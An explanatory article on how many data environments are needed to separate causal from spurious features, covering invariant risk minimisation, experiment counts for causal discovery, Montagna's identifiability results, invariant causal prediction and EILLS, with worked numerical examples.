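# How many environments are needed to separate causal from spurious features, and the limits of domain generalisation

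## What an environment is and what several of them can reveal

Domain generalisation is the problem of using data from a few settings to learn a predictor that works in other, unseen settings. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical diagnostic system that is developed with records from a few hospitals but will be used in many others. Each hospital has its own patients and equipment, and so its own data distribution. An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a country, a year or an experimental condition. In work on benchmarks, the usual term is "domain".

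Ordinary training, formally called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores these differences. It pools all the data and picks the predictor with the smallest average error. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes how this goes wrong with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, which means that its relation to the target is the same in every environment. The landscape is a spurious feature, because it predicts the target in training but its relation to the target changes between environments. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. A learner can detect that the link between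 cows and grass is unstable if each picture is labelled with its environment (here, the country), but not if the pictures are pooled without labels.

Most authors use the term "spurious features", although "spurious" is imprecise here. The target may itself cause such a feature, and a correlation between a cause and its effect is hardly spurious in the usual sense. For this reason, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses "environmental features" instead.

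### Causes and interventions

The theory uses terms from causal inference. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. The causal graph of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and most of this literature assumes that the graph has no cycles. An intervention is an outside change to the equation or the noise of one or more variables.

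*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a lawn sprinkler to explain how intervening differs from observing. If we select the days on which the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, some seasons will be over-represented, and rainfall differs by season. If we instead turn the sprinkler on for ten minutes regardless of the season, the season no longer influences the sprinkler. This is a hard intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes. A soft intervention changes how the variable responds to its causes, or how noisy it is, but the causes still affect it.

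On this account, different environments are one system under different interventions, which need not be planned. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) compare environments to the groups in a natural experiment. The base environment is the control group, and each auxiliary environment, a further setting that the researcher compares with the base, is a treatment group. In one of their examples, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, with employment in Pennsylvania, which did not. The comparison is informative only if wages affect employment in the same way in both states.

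Every such argument requires something to stay fixed across environments, and when the aim is to predict a target Y, this is usually the equation for Y. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, allow interventions on any variable except Y, even if the kind and location of the interventions are unknown. Arjovsky and colleagues also let the size of Y's noise vary, since this does not change the best rule for predicting Y from its causes.

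### Two environments and three variables

A simplified version of an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what a second environment can reveal. Its noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero.

- X1 = noise of variance 1
- Y = X1 + noise of variance 1
- X2 = Y + noise, of variance 1 in environment A and variance 4 in environment B

So X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The learner sees the values of all three variables but not the equations.

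The slope of a regression on one predictor is the covariance of predictor and target divided by the variance of the predictor. For X1, the covariance and variance are both 1 in each environment, so the slope is 1 in each. For X2, the covariance is 2 in each environment, but the variance is 2 + 1 = 3 in A and 2 + 4 = 6 in B, so the slope is 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B.

| Predictors used | Best rule in A | Squared error in A | Best rule in B | Squared error in B |
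|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | X1 | 1 | X1 | 1 |
| X2 | 2/3 X2 | 2/3 | 1/3 X2 | 4/3 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/2 X1 + 1/2 X2 | 1/2 | 4/5 X1 + 1/5 X2 | 4/5 |

In A, X2 predicts Y better than X1 does, and a learner who has data only from A cannot tell that X2 is an effect of Y. Because everything is Gaussian, the means, variances and covariances determine the whole distribution, and a chain that runs the other way reproduces all of them. In that chain, X2 comes first, with variance 3, Y equals 2/3 of X2 plus noise of variance 2/3, and X1 equals half of Y plus noise of variance 1/2. A fork in which Y causes both X1 and X2 can also produce the same distribution, so more data from A would not help the learner tell the three structures apart.

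A quantity is identifiable if unlimited samples from the data distributions, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The graph is not identifiable from A. *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2012) explains that, in general, linear Gaussian data determine the causal graph only up to a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

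A leaves the roles of X1 and X2 open if the learner knows only the stated assumptions, but further knowledge can settle them. Peters and Bühlmann prove that one environment is enough if all the noises have the same variance, as they do in A. The true chain has noise variances of 1, 1 and 1, while the reversed chain needs 3, 2/3 and 1/2, so a learner who knew that the variances were equal could identify the graph from A alone. Non-Gaussian noise or nonlinear equations can also make the two chains distinguishable.

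To fit B, the reversed chain needs Y to equal 1/3 of X2 plus noise of variance 4/3. To fit A, it needed Y to equal 2/3 of X2 plus noise of variance 2/3. Y's own equation would have to change between environments, which violates the assumption, so the reversed chain is ruled out and X2 is not a direct cause of Y. The rule that uses both predictors fails for the same reason, since its weights change from 1/2 each in A to 4/5 on X1 and 1/5 on X2 in B. Of the three regressions, only the one on X1 is the same in both environments.

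ERM does not find the invariant rule, which uses X1 alone. With equal amounts of data from A and B, the pooled regression gives 5/7 X1 + 2/7 X2. ERM selects this rule because it minimises the average squared error, which is about 0.71, against 1 for X1 alone. In a new environment where the noise of X2 has variance v, however, the squared error of the pooled rule is (25 + 4v)/49. This is 1 at v = 6 and about 8.7 at v = 100, while the error of X1 alone is 1 for every v. The invariant rule is therefore less accurate in environments like the old ones, and more accurate only if the new ones are different enough.

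### What a further environment has to change

Environment B exposes X2 as spurious, but it does not prove that X1 causes Y. The fork, in which Y causes both X1 and X2, still fits both environments: Y has variance 2 in each, X1 equals half of Y plus noise of variance 1/2 in each, and only the noise of X2 differs. Ten more environments that change only the noise of X2 would not rule out the fork.

A change to X1 is still missing, so let environment C be the same as A except that X1 has variance 4. The variance of Y then rises from 2 to 5, while the slope of Y on X1 stays at 1. In the fork, nothing causes Y, so its variance could rise only through an intervention on Y itself. If there is no such intervention, X1 must be a cause of Y.

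With only A and C, the learner would face a different problem. The joint regression gives X1 and X2 weights of one half each in both environments, so the learner could mistake X2 for a second direct cause. The number of environments needed depends on what each one changes. The learner needs all three here, but two would be enough if the second changed both the variance of X1 and the noise of X2.

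Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives two general conditions for identifying the direct causes of Y, either of which can fail without the other. The environments must disturb the effects of Y, so that no set of predictors containing an effect keeps a stable relation to Y. They must also disturb the causes, so that no set missing a cause keeps one. When both conditions hold, the direct causes are the smallest set of predictors with a stable relation to Y. Patel also ran simulations with five environments, varying only how strongly the interventions affected the causes. The overlap between the true causes and the set reported by the more cautious of his two procedures fell from 0.41 to 0.15 when the interventions affected the causes weakly, and to 0.03 when they did not affect them. In these failures, the procedure returned almost nothing rather than wrong causes.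 The data were synthetic, and even the best overlap, 0.41, was not high.

Two random halves of a dataset amount to one environment because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, they follow the same distribution. Shuffling data from different environments loses information. The original NIST images of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the popular MNIST dataset mixes the writers evenly between training and test data, which discards the information about what is stable from one writer to the next. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can produce real differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that the learner is meant to find.

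A redundant environment does no harm in principle. In the procedure of Peters and colleagues, adding an environment never shrinks the set of causes that the data can identify, as long as Y's equation stays the same. Whether an environment is redundant depends on the goal. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) proves that, for prediction, a new environment does not narrow the choice of predictors if the best invariant predictor so far keeps its relation to Y there. C settles whether X1 is a cause, but it is redundant for prediction because a learner with A and B would already predict from X1.

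### Four things to recover

Researchers who ask how many environments are enough may have any of at least four goals, and their answers cannot be compared until those goals are distinguished.

When every variable is measured, the most complete goal is to recover the whole causal graph, with every arrow among the variables. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, stresses that even the whole graph records only which variables enter which equations. Recovering the equations and the noise terms as well is harder. In his setting, a shift in a variable's mean is uninformative, because his proof relies on the shape of the distribution, which the shift does not change. In the three-variable example, however, a shift in the mean of X2 would have exposed X2 through the intercept of the regression.

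A more modest goal is to identify the direct causes of one target, while the arrows among the other variables can remain unknown. Peters and colleagues pursue this goal, and A, B and C together were enough to identify those causes.

Both goals require measurements of the relevant variables, which images do not provide. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that causation presumably runs between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. An object's position is then a latent variable, an unmeasured variable that the learner has to reconstruct from measured ones. To recover latent causal variables, the learner has to find the variables and work out their relations at the same time.

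The last goal is a predictor that is accurate in new environments, whether or not it relies on causal features. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many environments a learner must draw at random from a family to get a model that performs reasonably well on every member, seen or unseen. If the variance of X2's noise were at most 6 in every environment of the family, the pooled ERM rule would do at least as well as the causal one everywhere, and a learner with this goal would have no reason to prefer X1 alone.

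### How theorists count

Much of the theory concerns invariant predictors, which use only invariant features. A predictor that ignores its input can trivially qualify, so the aim is to find the best invariant predictor. Chen and colleagues define a method's environment complexity as the number of training environments it needs to recover an invariant predictor, given unlimited data in each.

Assuming unlimited data rules out failures caused by too few records, leaving those caused by missing environments. A learner with too few records may fail to tell a slope of 2/3 from a slope of 1/3, and more records will fix that. But if there is no environment B, no number of records from A will make up for it. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the same justification, as they want to study the method's behaviour without the effects of a finite sample.

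The resulting counts are therefore optimistic for practical use. In one of Patel's simulations, with five environments and a thousand candidate predictors, the overlap between the predictors selected by his less cautious procedure and the true causes was 0.06 with 250 samples and 0.50 with 2,000, although the environments could in principle identify just as much in both cases.

Papers differ in whether they count the base environment. Montagna and Locatello report that "only two" auxiliary environments are sufficient, which makes three with the base environment. From here on, counts include the base environment unless the text says otherwise. Counted this way, the published answers range from two environments to more than the number of spurious dimensions. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers want to recover and what they assume.

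## Recovering a whole causal graph when every variable is measured

The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines asked how many experiments a scientist needs to find every causal arrow among N measured variables, with no prior knowledge of which variables cause which. In each experiment, the scientist randomises one or more variables and observes the rest. Randomising is a hard intervention, so it cuts all the arrows into the randomised variables. Each experiment is an environment, and so is a study in which the scientist only observes.

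Their counts assume that the graph has no cycles and no hidden common causes, which are unmeasured variables that influence two or more of the measured ones. They also assume unlimited data without selection bias, and faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, not because two effects happen to cancel out. Under these assumptions, observational data are enough to identify which pairs of variables are adjacent, meaning joined by an arrow in either direction. The same data identify only some of the directions, and none if every pair is adjacent.

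### Randomising one variable at a time

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, prove that N − 1 experiments are enough to determine the causal relations among N > 2 variables if each experiment randomises at most one variable. In the worst case, all N − 1 are needed.

In one of their examples, Z causes Y, and both Z and Y cause X. Suppose the scientist unluckily randomises X first. X then varies independently of Y and Z, so X causes neither of them. But randomising X cuts any arrows into it, so the scientist cannot yet tell whether Y or Z causes X. The experiment does show that Y and Z are adjacent.

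The scientist randomises Y next. X now varies with Y, so Y causes X. Z does not vary with Y, but the two are adjacent, so Z causes Y. This experiment also shows that X and Z are adjacent, and the first experiment showed that X does not cause Z, so Z causes X. The graph is complete after two experiments, so the scientist never has to randomise Z.

The scientist never needs to randomise the last variable, because every arrow that touches it also touches a variable already randomised. Skipping two variables can leave the direction of an arrow unknown. If both cause all the remaining variables and one of the two also causes the other, the N − 2 experiments on the remaining variables show that the two are adjacent but not which is the cause. In the worst case, the scientist needs N − 1 experiments even when choosing each one based on earlier results.

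A cruder method would need far more than N − 1 experiments. A scientist could vary one variable while holding all the others fixed, and repeat this for every combination of fixed values. For ten genes with three expression levels each, Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that this could take 295,245 experiments, compared with nine for their procedure.

### Randomising many variables at once

The count falls much further if the scientist can randomise several variables independently in the same experiment. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines show that about log2(N) + 1 experiments are then enough.

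They consider each pair of variables separately. An experiment that randomises exactly one of the two tests for an arrow from that variable to the other. An experiment that leaves both unrandomised tests whether they are adjacent. An experiment that randomises both gives no information about the pair, because it cuts any arrow between them. To determine whether and in which direction an arrow connects the pair, the scientist needs either a test in each direction or one directional test and one adjacency test.

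With eight variables, the scientist can randomise half of them in each of three experiments:

| Variable | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | observe | observe | observe |
| V2 | observe | observe | randomise |
| V3 | observe | randomise | observe |
| V4 | observe | randomise | randomise |
| V5 | randomise | observe | observe |
| V6 | randomise | observe | randomise |
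| V7 | randomise | randomise | observe |
| V8 | randomise | randomise | randomise |

Experiment 1 splits the eight variables into two groups of four, experiment 2 splits each group of four into two groups of two, and experiment 3 splits each group of two into single variables. No two rows are the same, so every pair of variables gets at least one directional test. The logarithm appears because each experiment halves the groups, so three experiments are enough to separate eight variables.

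The first three experiments all randomise V8, which cuts every arrow into it. If V7 causes V8, for example, their results are the same as if there were no arrow. A fourth experiment, in which the scientist only observes, reveals which variables are adjacent to V8 and so completes the graph, for a total of log2(8) + 1 = 4 experiments.

Without V8, the same three experiments would be enough for the other seven variables. The exact number of experiments for N variables is therefore log2(N) rounded down, plus one. This is smaller than N − 1 when there are five or more variables, and for 1,000 variables it is 10 instead of 999. If the scientist can randomise at most two of the eight variables at a time, the number rises to five.

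These counts are for the worst case, in which every pair of variables is adjacent and the scientist happens to randomise effects before their causes. Eberhardt and colleagues note that prior knowledge about the graph can lower the count, and that their bounds do not cover how much data each experiment needs.

### Leaving the arrows in place

Randomising a variable destroys the evidence about its causes, but soft interventions preserve it. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, give the example of adding $10,000 a year to people's incomes instead of assigning incomes at random, so that income still depends on education and family background.

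They prove that a single experiment is enough if the scientist can apply soft interventions to many variables at once, switching each intervention on and off independently of the others. Suppose that X and Y are adjacent, and a switch controls an intervention on X. The scientist can find the direction of the arrow by checking whether the switch and Y vary together. If X causes Y, they do, because the switch affects Y through X. If Y causes X, the switch and Y are separate causes of X and vary independently.

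This single experiment contains many environments, because the test works only if the switches vary during the experiment, and each combination of settings has its own data distribution. The procedure also needs more data than randomisation does, because its independence tests condition on more variables. With only one soft intervention per experiment, the number of experiments needed goes back to N − 1.

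### Two auxiliary environments for a graph of any size

Montagna uses soft interventions too, but his environments change the noise of every variable at once. He proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones identify the whole graph, however many variables it has. The mechanisms (the model's equations) can be almost any invertible functions, but the noise must be Gaussian.

The proof first turns the graph into a pattern of zeros in a matrix. Because the equations are invertible, the variables determine the noise terms. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the noise terms with respect to the variables. Off the diagonal, the entry for noise i and variable j is zero exactly when variable j is not a direct cause of variable i. For example, the first link of the earlier chain is Y = X1 + noise. The noise of X1 is X1 itself and the noise of Y is Y − X1, so the rows of J are (1, 0)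 and (−1, 1), where the −1 corresponds to the arrow from X1 to Y.

The learner does not know J, but does know the density of the data in each environment. The matrix of second derivatives of the log-density is the sum of three parts:

- JᵀDJ, where D contains the second derivatives of the log-densities of the noise terms and is diagonal because the noise terms are independent
- a part that depends only on how the equations stretch or compress space
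- a part that is proportional to the first derivatives of the log-densities of the noise terms

Montagna subtracts the second derivatives in an auxiliary environment from those in the base environment. The stretching part cancels because the equations are the same in both. The third part vanishes at the point where every noise term equals its mean, because the slope of a Gaussian log-density is zero at the mean. The learner can find this point without knowing the equations, because the first derivatives of the two log-densities agree there.

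At that point, the two auxiliary environments give two matrices that the learner can compute:

H1 = JᵀΩ1J and H2 = JᵀΩ2J

Ω1 and Ω2 are both diagonal. If an auxiliary environment changes a noise term's variance from σ² in the base environment to rσ², the entry for that term is (1/r − 1)/σ², which is zero when the variance does not change.

H1 alone is compatible with many different matrices J, and so is H2. But the learner can combine them:

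H1⁻¹H2 = J⁻¹(Ω1⁻¹Ω2)J

The variances σ² cancel in Ω1⁻¹Ω2, which leaves one ratio per variable, (1/r2 − 1)/(1/r1 − 1), where r1 and r2 are the multipliers in the two auxiliary environments. These ratios are the eigenvalues of H1⁻¹H2, and the rows of J are its left eigenvectors. If all the ratios differ, the eigenvectors are unique except for their length and order. Any other model that fits the data must therefore have the same J, up to rescaling and reordering of the rows. Rescaling a row does not move its zeros, and only one order of the rows gives a graph without cycles. If two variables had the same ratio, mixtures of their two rows would fit equally well, and the pattern of zeros could not be recovered.

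Suppose the noise variances of X1 and Y are both 1 in the base environment. The first auxiliary environment doubles both, and the second doubles that of X1 and quadruples that of Y. The ratios are then 1 for X1 and 1.5 for Y. The rows of H1⁻¹H2 are (1, 0) and (−1/2, 3/2), and its left eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are the rows of J.

Regression slopes lead to the same conclusion. If Y caused X1, the slope of X1 on Y would be the same in every environment. The slope is 1/2 in the base environment and stays 1/2 in the first auxiliary environment, where every noise variance doubles. It drops to 1/3 in the second, where the variances change by different factors, so only the second auxiliary environment provides evidence about the direction of the arrow.

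In a linear model, one auxiliary environment would be enough if it multiplied every noise variance by a different factor. The stretching part is zero in a linear model, so the base environment isn't needed to cancel it and can supply an equation instead. The third environment is needed because the equations may be nonlinear.

### What the proof assumes

The small count depends on a long list of conditions:

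- The graph has no cycles, and there are no hidden common causes.
- The equations are smooth and invertible, and exactly the same in all three environments.
- The noise terms are independent and Gaussian.
- Each auxiliary environment changes the variance of every noise term. (If there are more than two auxiliary environments, the learner sorts them into two groups, and the combined change in each group must not cancel out for any noise term.)
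- The ratio described above is different for every variable.
- The peaks of the noise distributions stay where they are. Montagna acknowledges in an appendix that his theorem requires this implicitly. Multiplying a noise term whose mean is not zero would move its peak.
- Every arrow is visible at the point where the noise terms equal their means. If X1 has mean zero and Y = X1² + noise, the slope of Y on X1 is zero at that point, and the method misses the arrow.

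Hidden common causes add noise terms without adding measured variables, so the measured variables no longer determine the noise. Montagna concludes that his technique does not extend to nonlinear models with hidden common causes.

The Gaussian condition may be easier to relax. The proof requires only a point where the log-density of the noise is flat in every environment. Montagna tested two kinds of non-Gaussian noise. When the density had no flat point, his algorithm generally failed to find the direction of a single arrow. When the density had a flat point that moved between environments, the algorithm was right about 80% of the time in most set-ups with more than three environments.

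Montagna's main experiments, with synthetic Gaussian data, support the theory for small graphs. With two variables, three environments and 2,000 observations in each, the algorithm almost always found the right direction. On larger linear graphs, he counted the arrows that the estimated causal order (a ranking with causes before their effects) got wrong. The algorithm made about 75% fewer of these errors than a random order for 10 variables, 45% fewer for 20 and 30% fewer for 50. He describes the result for 50 variables as accurate, but a 30% reduction leaves most of the errors. With nonlinear equations, the reduction was 25% to 30% for five variables, and the algorithm did no better than chance for ten.

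### Other noise distributions and the MCD algorithm

In their 2026 follow-up, Montagna and Locatello drop the Gaussian condition and allow the noise distributions to change in ways other than scale. They still need two auxiliary environments in which every noise term shifts, and assume invertible equations, no cycles and no hidden common causes.

Their proof uses first derivatives and starts from the sinks, which are variables that cause no others. They subtract the log-density in an auxiliary environment from that in the base environment and differentiate the difference with respect to one variable. The result contains a term for that variable's own noise and a term for the noise of each variable it directly causes. For a sink, only the first term is present, and it is the product of a factor from the sink's equation and a factor from its noise. The factor from the equation is the same for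 both auxiliary environments, so dividing one result by the other removes it. The ratio then depends only on the sink's own noise, so it is independent of all the other variables. For any other variable, the noise of its effects enters the ratio, and the independence fails.

A learner can use this test to find a sink, remove it, and repeat until all the variables are in causal order. The learner can then recover the graph with ordinary independence tests. The proof requires the two auxiliary environments to differ in a suitable way. In a linear Gaussian model with two variables, this again means that the ratios must be distinct.

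Montagna and Locatello also prove that the learner can recover the equations, except that the scale on which each noise term is measured remains arbitrary. This solves a version of nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent sources from their mixtures. The auxiliary environments are needed only to find the causal order, after which the independence of the noise terms is enough to recover the equations.

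With the equations, the learner can answer counterfactual questions, such as what employment in New Jersey would have been if the state had not raised its minimum wage. The learner infers the noise terms from what actually happened, changes the equation for the wage, and recalculates employment. Montagna and Locatello warn that this conclusion depends heavily on assuming no cycles and no hidden common causes.

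They turned the proof into an algorithm called MCD (Multienvironment Causal Discovery) and tested it on random graphs with 3 to 20 variables. Each equation was either linear or a random neural network, and each environment had 3,000 observations. They measured error as the share of true arrows that the estimated order rules out, which is about 0.5 for a random order. With three environments, MCD's error was about 0.1 for 3 variables and 0.3 for 20. Using five or seven environments made no significant difference.

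Four established methods (CAM, RESIT, LiNGAM and NoGAM) did no better than chance on the same task. But they were designed for data from a single environment, and the equations and noise in the experiment violated their assumptions. The comparison shows that the extra environments contain useful information, but it doesn't show that MCD uses them better than another multi-environment method would.

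These experiments used only Gaussian noise, so they do not test the main advance over Montagna's earlier theorem. Montagna and Locatello present MCD mainly as a check on the theory rather than as a practical tool, and they have not tried it on real data.

### Why two does not contradict log2(N) + 1

As the number of variables grows, Montagna's count stays at three environments, including the base environment, while the count for randomised experiments increases. Both results are correct because they concern different kinds of environments and make different assumptions about the equations and the noise.

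Randomising all eight variables at once would give no information about the graph, because it would cut every arrow. Shifting all eight noise terms instead leaves the arrows in place, so one environment can provide evidence about every pair of variables.

The learner also uses the data differently. In Eberhardt and colleagues' procedure, the scientist works out which variables are independent in each experiment and combines these findings. The equations can take any form, and the variables need not be continuous. Montagna's learner compares the exact shapes of the densities across environments, which provides much more information, but only if the equations are smooth, invertible and the same in every environment.

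The difference in the counts is smaller than it may seem. For four to seven variables, both are three, and for two or three variables, randomised experiments need only two environments. The order is even reversed if we count every change to a single variable or noise term separately:

| Result | What each changed environment does | Environments for 8 variables | Single changes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
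| Eberhardt and colleagues | randomises one variable | 7 | 7 |
| Eberhardt and colleagues | randomises four variables | 4, including one with no change | 12 |
| Montagna | rescales all eight noise terms | 3, including the base | 16 |

### Could a natural environment shift every noise term?

An experimenter knows which variables were randomised, but a researcher who uses hospitals or countries as environments has to assume that the differences between them affect every noise term and change none of the equations.

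The best support Montagna offers comes from genetics. Several studies model gene perturbations as changes in the distributions of variables that leave the mechanisms fixed, and one discusses environments that multiply the noise variances, as his theorem requires. But these are modelling assumptions, and even if the mechanisms do stay fixed, a perturbation need not affect the noise of every gene.

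Montagna and Locatello's minimum-wage example meets half of the requirement. The effect of wages may well have been the same in both states, but the reform changed only one variable and didn't shift all the noise. The comparison also took the causal graph as given. Their other example is a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, in which former European colonies are the environments and institutions have the same effect on prosperity in each. Colonies differ in so many ways that a shift in every noise term is more plausible, but so is a change in at least one equation. Climate, for example, could affect how institutions work, and it could also be a hidden common cause of institutions and prosperity.

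Two real populations probably never have exactly the same variance in anything, so every noise term shifts at least a little. Both papers argue similarly that their conditions on the environments fail only by coincidence. However, two real populations are also unlikely to have exactly the same equations, and neither theorem covers equations that are only approximately the same. The relative size of the noise shifts and the equation changes therefore matters in practice.

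The simulations do not settle this, because their equations never change and their noise shifts are large. In Montagna's experiments on linear graphs, the variances grew by factors of 2 to 10. A financial crisis might increase variances that much, but if it multiplied the variance of every shock by the same factor, it would be as uninformative as the doubling in the example above. Traders may also respond to the same news differently in a crisis, which would change the equations.

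Deliberate interventions would make the assumptions more credible. If noise enters each equation additively, a scientist could create both auxiliary environments by adding independent random amounts to every variable, in different proportions each time. But this requires access to every variable, which is at least as much access as randomised experiments require.

Montagna and Locatello acknowledge that their assumption that every noise term shifts is a strong one for large graphs. They show that a learner can detect from the data when some noise terms have not shifted, but how much of the graph is identifiable in that case is still an open question.

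## Invariant causal prediction: finding the causes of one target

Finding only the direct causes of one target Y does not require every noise term to shift. Peters and colleagues developed invariant causal prediction (ICP) for this goal, and it assumes that Y's equation stays the same in every environment.

### Testing every subset

ICP has three steps:

1. For every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one, test whether it has the same relation to Y in every environment.
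2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the variables that appear in all of them.

In the linear version, a subset passes if a single regression rule fits every environment and its residual (the part of Y the rule leaves unexplained) has the same distribution in each. Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The slower one fits a regression to all but one environment and checks whether it predicts the remaining environment as well as it should. The faster one fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

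The earlier three-variable example, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, has four subsets to test. Environment B differs from A only in the noise of X2, and C differs from A only in the variance of X1. With unlimited data, the results are:

| Subset | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| none | passes (variance of Y is 2 in both) | fails (variance 2 and 5) |
| X1 | passes (slope 1 in both) | passes (slope 1 in both) |
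| X2 | fails (slopes 2/3 and 1/3) | fails (slopes 2/3 and 5/6) |
| X1 and X2 | fails (weights change) | passes (weights 1/2 and 1/2 in both) |
| Variables in every passing subset | none | X1 |

With A and B, the empty set passes, so ICP returns nothing. With A and C, it correctly returns X1. But neither A nor C changes the equation for X2, so these two environments are not enough to determine how strongly X1 affects Y. The effect is 1 if X1 is the only cause and 1/2 if X2 is also a cause. ICP's confidence interval for the effect covers every subset that passes, so it includes both values. With A, B and C, only {X1} passes, and the effect is 1.

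### The guarantee and its price

If the researcher runs each test at the 5% level, the probability that ICP returns any variable that is not a direct cause is at most 5%. This holds even with thousands of tests, which would normally produce many errors, because the guarantee depends only on the test of the true set of causes. That set is one of the subsets, and it fails its test at most 5% of the time. Whenever it passes, ICP can only return variables from that set, whatever happens in the other tests.

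However, ICP may return only some of the causes, or none. With a single environment, the empty set passes the invariance test, so ICP returns no causes. The same can happen if the environments are too similar or if there are too few data to reject the wrong subsets. An empty result therefore does not mean that Y has no causes.

The guarantee also depends on the assumptions. If an intervention affects Y directly, usually no subset passes, so ICP again returns nothing. Hidden common causes can be worse, because ICP may then return a variable that is not a direct cause. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under faithfulness, any such variable is still an indirect cause.

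In simulations with two environments and 100 kinds of random linear model, ICP kept its rate of false selections to about 5%, while each of six other procedures reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP did less well at finding the exact set of causes. It did best in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussian noise.

### When ICP finds all the causes

Peters and colleagues give several conditions under which unlimited data reveal every direct cause of Y. Each condition assumes linear equations with Gaussian noise in the base environment, no cycles and no hidden common causes.

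One sufficient condition for identifying the causes of Y is that each other variable has an environment that intervenes on it alone. With p candidate variables, this gives p + 1 environments, including the base. The intervention can fix the variable at a value other than its usual mean, or change the mean or variance of its noise. If a subset omits a cause but seems to fit the base environment, its residual still depends on at least one of the variables. At least one of those variables does not affect any of the others. The environment that intervenes on it changes the distribution of the residual, so the subset fails the invariance test.

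The fixed value has to differ from the mean because effects can cancel. Suppose a one-unit increase in either W or Z directly raises Y by one unit, and a one-unit increase in W lowers Z by one unit. W's direct effect on Y then cancels its effect through Z. If the noises of W and Z have the same distribution with mean zero, fixing W at zero in one environment and Z at zero in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP misses both causes.

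Two environments are enough, however many variables there are, if the second disturbs the noise of every variable except Y at once. In the main version of this condition, the disturbance multiplies each noise term by a random factor that varies from one observation to the next. The equations for the variables other than Y may change too. A researcher might get such data by pooling many experiments whose side effects are hard to control, such as gene deletions.

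This is one environment fewer than Montagna needs for the whole graph, but ICP requires Y's noise to stay the same, whereas his theorem requires it to change along with the noise of every other variable.

A single intervention on one variable can also be enough, for almost all values of the model's coefficients. The variable must be a cause of Y, every other cause of Y must affect it directly, and it must affect none of them. Environment C is the simplest case, since X1 is Y's only cause.

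### The yeast study

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. They had 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lacked one gene. They wanted to find pairs in which one gene affects the activity of another, and then check these pairs against the deletions.

The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. The researchers divided the strains into three groups to keep the results used for checking predictions out of the training data. To test whether a gene was a cause, they left out the group containing the strain without that gene. They also left out the strain without the target gene, since ICP does not allow interventions on the target.

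The researchers counted a pair as correct if deleting the first gene pushed the activity of the second into the top or bottom 1% of its values in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this criterion. ICP returned eight pairs that they could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would get five or more right less than once in a thousand tries. The eight highest-ranked pairs from each of four other methods included only one or two correct ones.

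The success rate depended on the settings. When the researchers relaxed their requirement on model fit, ICP returned 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. They acknowledge that the data probably violate the assumptions that the equations are linear and that there are no hidden common causes.

Six correct pairs is very few. The deletions can be used to check about nine million pairs, and if 9.2% of them are real effects, that is roughly 800,000 effects. Many of those are probably indirect, which ICP does not look for, and the researchers kept only results in which ICP identified a single cause. Even so, ICP must have missed many real effects. The deletions also cannot show whether the six correct pairs are direct effects.

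### Too many subsets

The number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Peters and colleagues tested all 8,192 subsets of 13 variables in another study, on how far American pupils got in education. Thirty variables would have about a billion subsets, and 100 would have about 10^30.

If the empty set passes, ICP will return no variables regardless of which other subsets pass, so a researcher can stop early. Otherwise, the researcher can limit the size of the subsets or select promising variables first. The yeast study did both, with ten candidate genes per target and at most three genes in a subset, which leaves 176 subsets to test. But if the preselection drops a true cause, the guarantee no longer holds.

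### Choosing the most accurate invariant rule

ICP is cautious because it returns only what all the passing subsets have in common. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, instead look for the invariant rule that predicts best. Their estimator, EILLS, minimises

total squared error + γ × penalty

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the penalty, take each variable that the rule uses, find its covariance with the rule's residual in each environment, and add up the squares. The penalty is zero if the rule is the best linear rule for its variables in every environment.

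With A and B, the pooled ERM rule is 5/7 X1 + 2/7 X2. The covariance of its residual with X2 is 3/7 in A and −3/7 in B. These cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary regression does not reveal the problem, but their squares sum to a penalty of 18/49. At γ = 2, the rule that uses X1 alone already has the lowest total of loss plus γ times the penalty. EILLS finds the cause from the same two environments in which ICP returns nothing.

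The identification condition for this to work in general is that every subset that includes a variable correlated with Y's noise has different best weights in at least two environments. Two environments can be enough to satisfy it, however many variables there are.

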